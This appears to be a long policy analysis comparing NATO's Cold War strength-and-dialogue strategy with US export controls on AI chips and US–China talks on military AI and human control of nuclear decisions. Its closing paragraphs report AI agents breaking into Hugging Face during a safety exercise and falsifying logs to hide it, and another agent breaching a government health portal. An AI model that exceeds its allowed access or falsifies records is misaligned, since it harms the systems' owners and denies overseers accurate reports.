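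Polish and Baltic leaders could fairly have asked why NATO was still hedging. In the invented example of costs, strength alone is the better choice once a government puts the chance of hostility above 80 percent, and many of these leaders probably put it that high after Russia annexed Crimea. But ending the NATO-Russia Council would have freed hardly any resources for defence, because it cost little to keep.

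The gas trade is much stronger evidence of complacency. German governments had defended energy trade since the Cold War partly because it gave Moscow something to lose, so it was an extension of the dialogue track as well as a business. In September 2015, eighteen months after the annexation of Crimea, a group of European companies agreed with Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, to build Nord Stream 2, a second pipeline under the Baltic to Germany. That autumn the German chemical company BASF completed a deal that gave Gazprom Germany's largest gas storage site. By 2021, according to the International Energy Agency, Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports. Gazprom let the German storage site run nearly empty before the invasion of Ukraine.

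Dependence on Russian gas was avoidable. Lithuania, which had bought all its gas from Gazprom, opened a floating terminal for liquefied gas in late 2014, while Germany had none until December 2022. Kühn had warned about economic vulnerabilities in 2015, but the anniversary essay in the Berlin Policy Journal did not mention gas.

It is harder to say how much this dependence on Russian gas contributed to the war. It did not stop European governments from imposing heavy sanctions and arming Ukraine, at a high price to their own consumers. Putin may have expected it to stop them, but nobody outside his circle can show that he did. The episode does establish that talks can weaken a government without reducing its armed forces. A hedge that requires talks not to erode strength therefore has to count dependence on anything the rival could withhold in a crisis. In this case responsibility was divided,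 with NATO planning the forces while companies and national governments made the gas contracts.

### Whether the forces were too small

Another explanation is that the strength track was too weak from the start. The allies had cut their armies for two decades before Crimea, and they responded cautiously. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran war games in 2014 and 2015 and found that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours. The four battlegroups that NATO then deployed totalled no more than about 4,000 soldiers. Analysts for the European Leadership Network described NATO as torn between wanting to show restraint and worrying that its posture was too weak, which often made its signals confusing.

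Part of this restraint came from the dialogue track. In a 1997 agreement with Russia, NATO had said it would not permanently station substantial combat forces in its new member states under the security conditions of the time. In 2016 the allies sent troops in rotation so that they could say they were still keeping to the agreement, although Russia had broken much of it. Rotating the troops may have been worthwhile as reassurance, but it limited the forces.

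Yet Russia attacked Ukraine, which NATO had not promised to defend, rather than the places where NATO was weakest. Joe Biden had publicly ruled out sending American troops to Ukraine in December 2021. Another brigade in Estonia would hardly have changed Russian calculations about Kyiv, but stronger Ukrainian forces might have. The United States began supplying anti-tank missiles only in 2018, and in January 2022 Germany was still refusing to send weapons and offered 5,000 helmets instead. Russia seems to have planned on Kyiv falling within days, so evidence that the city would hold out might have done more to deter an attack than any forces stationed on allied territory. However, arming Ukraine heavily could also have led Moscow to attack sooner.

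The explanation is therefore right that strength was lacking but wrong about where. Deterrence depended on whether Russia expected to fail in Ukraine, which a spending total such as 2 percent of GDP does not measure.

### Whom the pairing protected

The remaining explanation is that the policy worked as intended, by deterring attacks on NATO members. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, neither of which belonged to NATO, and never sent its army into a member state. Czechoslovakia was also outside the alliance when Soviet-led forces invaded it in 1968.

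This reading fits the record best, with two qualifications. First, Russia may never have intended to attack a member, in which case there was no attack for NATO to deter. Second, members suffered other kinds of attack. The Czech government holds Russian military intelligence responsible for a 2014 explosion at an ammunition depot that killed two people, and Britain blames Russia for using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which led to the death of a British woman. The Harmel Report had also committed NATO to deterring "other forms of pressure", and NATO did less well at that.

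The explanation is also too lenient on the allies if it treats Ukraine as somebody else's loss. In Warsaw they had declared that a sovereign and stable Ukraine was "key to Euro-Atlantic security". The war then cost them heavily in energy, aid and rearmament. Defence spending by the allies other than the United States reached 2.3 percent of GDP in 2025, according to NATO. By its own stated aims, the alliance had an interest in Ukraine that its deterrence did not cover, and it relied on dialogue alone to protect that interest from a rival that turned out to be hostile there.

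A hedge therefore has to meet the four conditions separately for each thing a government could not bear to lose. NATO members had eight years after Crimea to adjust their policy and used them unevenly, but they still had ample warning when Russia invaded Ukraine. Ukraine had no guarantee to strengthen during those years. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed outside the alliance throughout the Cold War, responded to the invasion by applying to join in May 2022.

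## Chip export controls compared with NATO's military strength

The strength track of US policy toward China on AI consists mainly of export controls. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Since November 2026, it has also restricted renting them. Like NATO's divisions, these controls are broadly meant to preserve power against a rival, but they do so by withholding access to chips from that rival.

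### Why the United States controls compute

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems). Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and customs officers cannot stop them at a border, but advanced chips are physical goods that very few companies can make. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest features. Nearly all of this production relies on American software or equipment, which is Washington's basis for claiming authority over chips made abroad.

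The official reasons are military. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the latest rule, officials list weapons development, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation among the things that advanced models could support. (The rule refers to "Super Intelligence" because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use.)

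Washington also restricts sales to civilian companies. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government tries to make the best commercial AI available to its armed forces. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls therefore cannot effectively target the military alone.

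The best public evidence of what the Chinese military wants comes from its own purchasing documents. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, summarises a study of thousands of them. They include requests for drone swarms, decision-support systems for commanders and tools that might track American submarines, and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek appear repeatedly. The military can therefore benefit from American chips either by buying them through third-party distributors or by adopting models that Chinese companies trained on them. Bresnick favours stricter controls but concedes that several military uses, especially recognising objects in images, may not need advanced chips. The documents show only what officers hope to buy, which may differ from what works in a war.

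### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau added advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to its list of controlled goods. According to Converge Digest's *Summary of New US Multilateral Controls*, the Bureau also required licences for goods going to Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, and extended its authority over some foreign-made products.

These controls covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but had slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the Bureau for relying on connection speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale.

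Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reports that the Bureau dropped the connection test in October 2023. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Data-centre chips needed a licence at a TPP of 4,800 or more, or at a lower TPP if they packed their performance into a small area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368 but plenty of fast memory, so it was better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

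Rhodium Group's *All In* describes the 2023 rules as a bet that time and innovation favoured the United States. It adds that officials assumed they could manage the resulting tension with "diplomatic guardrails". NATO's ministers in 1967 thought that military strength would make diplomacy possible, whereas US officials assumed that diplomacy would contain the tension caused by the rules.

In December 2024 the Bureau also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, and added 140 companies and other bodies to its trade blacklist. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The rule would also have controlled some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Morrison Foerster's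 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on direct sales to China then changed several times. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July it reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25 percent.

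The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. Officials had previously refused licences by default, but now they would judge each application on its merits. The Federal Register notice limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number sold for use in the United States. Sellers must also show that the exports will not divert factory capacity from American customers, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users.

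The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. Yet by June 2026 the Chinese government had not approved any imports of it. Bresnick calls the approach a "tech détente" and attributes it to China's restrictions on rare earth exports. If he is right, the United States was relaxing its chip controls, the counterpart to NATO's military strength, under pressure. NATO's ministers had ruled out one-sided cuts in the hope of good behaviour, though they meant cuts to troops needed to stop an invasion.

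### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. After 2022, data centres in Southeast Asia bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers over the internet. The October 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China but, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, did not expressly mention rented compute.

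The new rule is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect before the Bureau had collected public comments. To find out whether a shipment needs a licence under its central provision, an exporter has to work through five questions:

1. Does the shipment contain advanced AI chips, servers built around them, or related software or technology?
2. Is it going to a data centre outside the United States? Any country counts, including close allies.
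3. Does the data centre provide compute, or will it, to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran? A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of them.
4. Does that compute come to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum over all the chips involved? Data centres that share work as a single system count together.
5. Does the exporter know this? Awareness of a high probability is enough, and the Bureau presumes knowledge if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers.

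If every answer is yes, the exporter needs a licence, and officials decide case by case. The threshold is low. Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 of these chips stay just under the limit and 758 exceed it. Newer chips reach it sooner, according to the National Law Review's figures:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
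| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, so the cluster had about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the new limit. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That rule counted chips shipped to a buyer, whereas the new limit counts compute made available to Chinese and other listed companies.

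If a data centre begins supplying Chinese customers above the limit after the chips are delivered, its operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them. Data centres that were already doing so before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The Bureau exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

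The rule still does not cover a Chinese company that rents a chip installed in Virginia, because the chip has not been exported. The limit also applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so a company could in principle rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. That arrangement would suit running models for many users much better than training one large model.

The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only certain preapproved companies take part. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to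 have advanced chips made at foreign factories. The Bureau formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control on model weights.

The Bureau may lack the legal authority for part of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau's earlier advice that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user. The Bureau supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it this power but has not become law. It now also maintains that the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was using more than half of a data centre's compute, and it has invited violators to report themselves. A company that relied on the earlier advice has reason to challenge that claim in court.

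### A balance of forces and the largest possible lead

NATO's ministers wanted enough forces "to assure the balance". Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set a different standard for advanced chips in September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls. He said that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

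A military balance can in principle satisfy both sides, and it gives them a point at which to stop building up. Only one rival can have the largest possible lead, and a country that seeks it never has a lead large enough to stop, so any Chinese progress becomes a reason for another export restriction.

Sullivan's standard is easier to defend if leads in AI tend to grow, because better models help researchers build the next ones. A country that accepted a balance could then fall behind quickly and have no way to catch up. NATO's planners did not face that problem with nuclear weapons, since a somewhat larger Soviet arsenal would not have saved Soviet cities from retaliation. Nobody yet knows how much AI leads compound.

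Sullivan's standard also no longer describes American policy well. The United States bars exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China but considers licences for the older H200. This is close to the sliding scale Sullivan rejected, under which China may buy chips that are a generation or more behind.

NATO's forces were meant to make an attacker expect both failure and unacceptable losses. Chip controls threaten neither directly. China loses the chips whether it attacks Taiwan or leaves it alone, so a control already in force gives Chinese leaders no reason not to attack.

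Controls could still contribute to deterrence indirectly. If scarce compute kept Chinese military AI behind, Chinese commanders might be less confident that an attack would succeed. Each step in that argument is uncertain, and the effect would take years. Bresnick more modestly calls controls a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time to prepare. On that view, American forces deter China, and the controls make their task easier.

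Threatening further controls could deter China in the ordinary sense, but only while it still depends on chips that Washington allows it to buy. Some supporters of chip sales similarly argue that selling keeps China dependent on American technology. Bresnick replies that Beijing already assumes Washington could cut it off at any time, and will keep subsidising its own industry whatever Washington sells. His point weakens the case for selling, but it also weakens any threat to stop, because a rival already preparing for the loss has less to fear from it.

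The November rule's clearest deterrent threat is to third countries. Officials warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on their own chip purchases. This is deterrence by punishment, because Malaysia and Singapore now have to consider these possible penalties before ignoring evasion.

### CoCom, the closer Cold War parallel

NATO's members ran their own export controls outside the alliance through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950. Its members agreed not to sell communist countries arms, nuclear materials or a longer list of civilian goods with military uses, such as advanced machine tools, electronics and later computers. No treaty bound them, but a member that wanted to sell a listed item was supposed to get the consent of all the others.

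According to Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, CoCom's members adopted stricter limits on trade with China than with the Soviet Union in 1952, during the Korean War. Once the fighting stopped, Japan and the European allies wanted to drop this "China differential", and it ended in 1957. The United States kept its own embargo until 1971, while British trade with China grew from $73.5 million in 1950 to $1.1 billion in 1970. Gray concludes that allies tolerated the harshest controls while the threat felt immediate, and that commercial interests returned once the threat receded.

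Détente loosened export controls on the Soviet Union. In 1969 Congress replaced the 1949 export law with one more favourable to trade. Three years later Washington approved the sale of American machines for grinding miniature ball bearings, which critics later blamed for making Soviet missiles more accurate. Western companies also equipped a huge truck factory on the Kama River, and the Soviet army used its trucks in Afghanistan. After the Soviet invasion, the United States tightened its controls again and stopped supporting exceptions for Moscow. Western governments had used the same goods for both deterrence and détente, withholding them for security and selling them to improve relations.

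By 1985, according to Gray, 95 percent of American applications to CoCom concerned China, which Washington was helping to arm against the Soviet Union. CoCom's members agreed to close it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each government decide for itself what to license.

It is hard to tell whether CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. The Soviet computer industry fell years behind, but its leaders' decision in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 instead of developing their own designs made it very difficult to catch up. The KGB also ran a large programme to steal Western technology, and Moscow would hardly have gone to such trouble for goods it could easily buy or make. But the thousands of pages about the programme that a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, passed to French intelligence in the early 1980s showed how much was getting through.

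In the best-known case, a subsidiary of Toshiba and a Norwegian state company illegally sold equipment for shaping submarine propellers to the Soviet navy in the early 1980s. American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines quieter, although the submarines were already getting quieter before the equipment arrived.

Central planning is the main alternative explanation for the Soviet lag. Soviet factories had little incentive to adopt new methods, and the country also lagged in consumer goods that were not under embargo. CoCom probably delayed particular military technologies by some years, but it did not keep the Soviet Union from matching the United States in long-range missiles. China is a harder target because its companies compete with one another and manufacture on an enormous scale, but it is also more vulnerable because modern AI depends on advanced chips that only a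 few factories in the world can make.

### Evidence on what the controls have achieved

The strongest evidence that the controls work is the shortage of good chips in China. Bresnick cites reports that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. ByteDance and Alibaba also train models in third countries, which they would have less reason to do if they could buy equivalent chips at home.

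Renting chips abroad, however, has offset part of the shortage. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. On this estimate, the earlier controls missed a large source of compute, much of which the November rule could cut off if officials refuse most licences. But the United States is also prepared to license H200 sales to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that these sales would give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get. If Beijing approved the imports, large direct sales could replace much of the rented capacity.

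Smuggling is harder to measure because the people who know the totals have reason to hide them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes early cases of evasion, in which the Chinese company iFlyTek rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties and SenseTime was accused of buying banned parts through intermediaries. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that American officials have more recently come to suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. His claim does not distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones.

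If he is right, the progress of Chinese models is weak evidence of whether China could manage without American chips. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and Singh reports that observers saw it as a major step towards narrowing the gap with leading models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, at a much lower price. Chinese developers have made this progress despite the shortage of chips at home.

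Several things besides smuggling could explain that. Chinese developers may use compute more efficiently, and they can learn from American models' published methods and outputs. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that American officials underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. Test scores are also a poor measure of how many users a company can serve or how many experiments it can run at once, which is where a chip shortage would show up first. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

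The controls may also have strengthened China's own chip industry. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made at 7 nanometres, well beyond the 14 to 16 nanometre level to which American rules were meant to limit it. The Chinese government has since told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from domestic producers. Beijing had made semiconductors a priority years before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese customers, who had preferred Nvidia, a reason to help Huawei improve.

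That effort has not yet ended China's dependence on American technology. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has trained a model on domestic chips, but large companies still rely on Nvidia's CUDA software for most of their training. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. If V5 performs well and outsiders can verify which chips DeepSeek used, it would be better evidence of Chinese independence than anything available now.

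## US–China AI talks and the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions

Dialogue is a much less developed part of US policy toward China on AI than chip controls. Between May 2024 and early December 2026, the two governments publicly confirmed only two rounds of official talks on AI, one in Geneva and one in New York. Their presidents also affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The nuclear statement is the best known of these results, but its value is the hardest to judge because neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it.

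### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two governments issued separate summaries instead of a joint statement and set no date for a second round.

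In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, Camp and Bachman (2025) call the results of the talks modest. Sun Chenghao is more positive in his chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing. He describes Geneva as the point at which AI became a standing item between the governments, but this overstates its importance because no second Geneva round followed. In 2024 the two countries also co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI, but neither resolution dealt with weapons.

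Biden and Xi met in Lima during an Asia-Pacific summit on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House wrote afterwards that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and had stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese foreign ministry published nearly the same sentences in Chinese, so there is little room to dispute what the two leaders endorsed.

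The summaries differ in what surrounds those sentences. The Chinese one includes Xi's red lines, Taiwan among them, and his objection to American technology restrictions, while the American one includes Biden's complaints about Chinese support for Russia's arms industry. The presidents signed nothing. Each government published its own record of the conversation, which it could later interpret more narrowly.

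Even sympathetic experts paraphrase the Lima statement in ways that broaden it. Sun writes that nuclear weapons must always be "under human control", and Camp and Bachman write that the presidents agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. The statement concerns only the decision to use the weapons.

The United States committed to human control of nuclear decisions before China did. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same, but neither did so at the time. China had long promised never to use nuclear weapons first and had called for human control of military AI in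 general, but it had not linked that position to nuclear weapons. In July 2024 China suspended its arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

The agreement therefore surprised outsiders. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters he was worried about the long-term risk if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". He said he was not claiming that anyone had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Sullivan also distinguished arms control, which limits the number and location of a state's weapons, from nuclear risk reduction, which tries to prevent mistakes and miscalculation. By his account, the Lima agreement was never meant to limit Chinese or American forces.

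Sullivan explained what Washington wanted from the negotiation, but he said much less about why Beijing agreed. Michael Sheridan, a biographer of Xi writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, suggests that Vladimir Putin's loose talk about nuclear weapons had alarmed Chinese leaders. That is plausible, though Sheridan infers it from Xi's character and from Chinese diplomacy toward Moscow, and cites no Chinese account of the talks. It may also have helped that the promise required little of China and that the president receiving it was about to leave office.

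### What "human control" leaves open

Before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, sensors pick up a possible attack, officers judge whether it is real, planners match weapons to targets, and advisers present a short list of options. Crews then carry out the leader's order. The Lima statement covers only the leader's decision, so AI could do most of the work before it without either country violating the statement.

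The early steps in a nuclear launch decision can matter more than the last one. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged the alarm to be false and told his superiors so. He had no authority to launch anything. If software had done his job and passed the warning on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the launch decision, but they would have been making it based on a false report of an attack.

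Targeting raises a similar problem. A leader may choose among three options, but whoever or whatever drew them up has already made much of the decision. Advice is harder still to classify. If a system gives a 97 percent probability of attack and recommends immediate retaliation, the leader is formally free to refuse but may have perhaps ten minutes to find a reason. According to the Pentagon, China is moving toward a posture in which it could launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming weapons land. Having less time to decide makes a leader more likely to simply confirm what a machine recommends.

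The 2022 American commitment is broader on this point because it covers actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as executing one. The presidents left that word out at Lima. Neither government has explained why, but both armed forces have reasons to want AI in warning and planning, where it may both catch and cause errors. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and argues that both sides should also weigh its benefits. He proposes dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, assessing the risk at each, and agreeing on red lines. As of early December 2026, neither government had announced starting this work.

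Verification would be very difficult even with a precise definition. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch a missile being cut up. To verify human control of nuclear decisions, they would need access to the command systems that each country guards most closely, because knowledge of how those systems work could help an enemy disable them. They would also have to check software and procedures, and the same program could wait for an officer's approval during an inspection and skip it a week later. A government would get unmistakable proof of a violation only in a nuclear war. China is also becoming more secretive about its nuclear forces, according to American defence intelligence.

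In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which called for human control and oversight of those systems. More than a hundred states voted for it, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. The vote suggests that agreement between Washington and Beijing does not extend far beyond human control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, although a government can reject a text without rejecting its central idea, and nuclear powers generally resist attempts by the Assembly to regulate their command systems. The vote also makes Sun's proposal that the two countries take the Lima principle to the UN and win over Britain, France and Russia look harder.

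### The gap of 2025 and the new talks of 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered a new policy centred on American dominance in AI. In April, Camp and Bachman noted that his administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks. They wanted an official dialogue on military AI that would build on Lima. The governments held no official round that year. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI but did not say how.

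The leaders met again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, promised a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP news agency report, attributes the change of mood partly to the American company Anthropic's recent decision to withhold its Mythos model from public release because hackers might exploit it. The report also notes that little cooperation had followed the 2024 nuclear statement.

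The first round of AI talks under Trump took place in New York on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that they discussed AI alongside trade. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to the business news service 第一财经's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Diplomats and White House technology officials had led the Geneva talks, whereas officials who negotiate tariffs led this round. That gave AI a regular place in a busy schedule of meetings, but neither Bessent nor He commands anyone who operates weapons.

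Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at their Washington summit a few days later. They agreed to continue the dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Chinese accounts call them the China–US AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

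Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought these results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. He argued that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still saw some value in the talks because they could help each government better understand the dangers.

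### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new rule on rented chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an important agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the official term for AI). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

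Bessent's phrase "any military decisions" would include a drone's decision whether to fire at a truck, while "major military actions" might exclude everything smaller than an offensive. Later in the interview he returned to the narrower version, saying both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. "Involved" is also weaker than "control" in the Lima statement, because a person who approves a list of targets without reading it is still involved.

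Trump was vaguer, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times. The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for details.

The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. According to Global Times (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That could refer to weapons, but it could equally refer to the fear that advanced models might escape their developers' control. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary also mentions no limits on military systems. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*,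 no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement.

| Statement | What humans keep | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A place "in the loop" | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Bessent's account of Shenzhen, 2026 | Involvement | "Major" military actions, and in one phrase any military decision |
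| Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, 2026 | Control | AI in general |

Bessent's account may be accurate despite China's silence. Leaders often say things in private that their officials leave out of a summary, and nothing in the Xinhua text contradicts him. But in 2024 both governments published the same sentence, while in 2026 only the United States described a military commitment, through its treasury secretary, on television. China can disown that commitment without contradicting anything it has published. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, it is better to treat it as an American description of a conversation than as a successor to the Lima statement.

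Both militaries are also moving quickly into the area that such a promise would restrict. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster and act before its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

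### The round due in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would advance at the Shenzhen summit and should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The Chinese agenda was somewhat different. A person on the Chinese negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that there had been too little time in September and that the specifics would have to wait until November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists common standards for classifying risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider role for other countries. Only incident reporting clearly appeared on both lists.

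*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both governments had confirmed the round for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), from the Chinese business publication Caixin, still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. In early December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear and added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

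By early December, neither government was known to have published an agenda, a list of participants or a result for the 27 November round. Officials may have met quietly or online, as they did for part of the preparation. They may also have let the date pass because Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### How the incident channel would work

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The AI channel has a similar purpose. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, writes in the same collection as Sun that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, a government may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese power grid by accident,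 a prompt warning from Washington might keep Beijing from retaliating.

Such accidents have already happened in friendly countries. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably trigger an alert.

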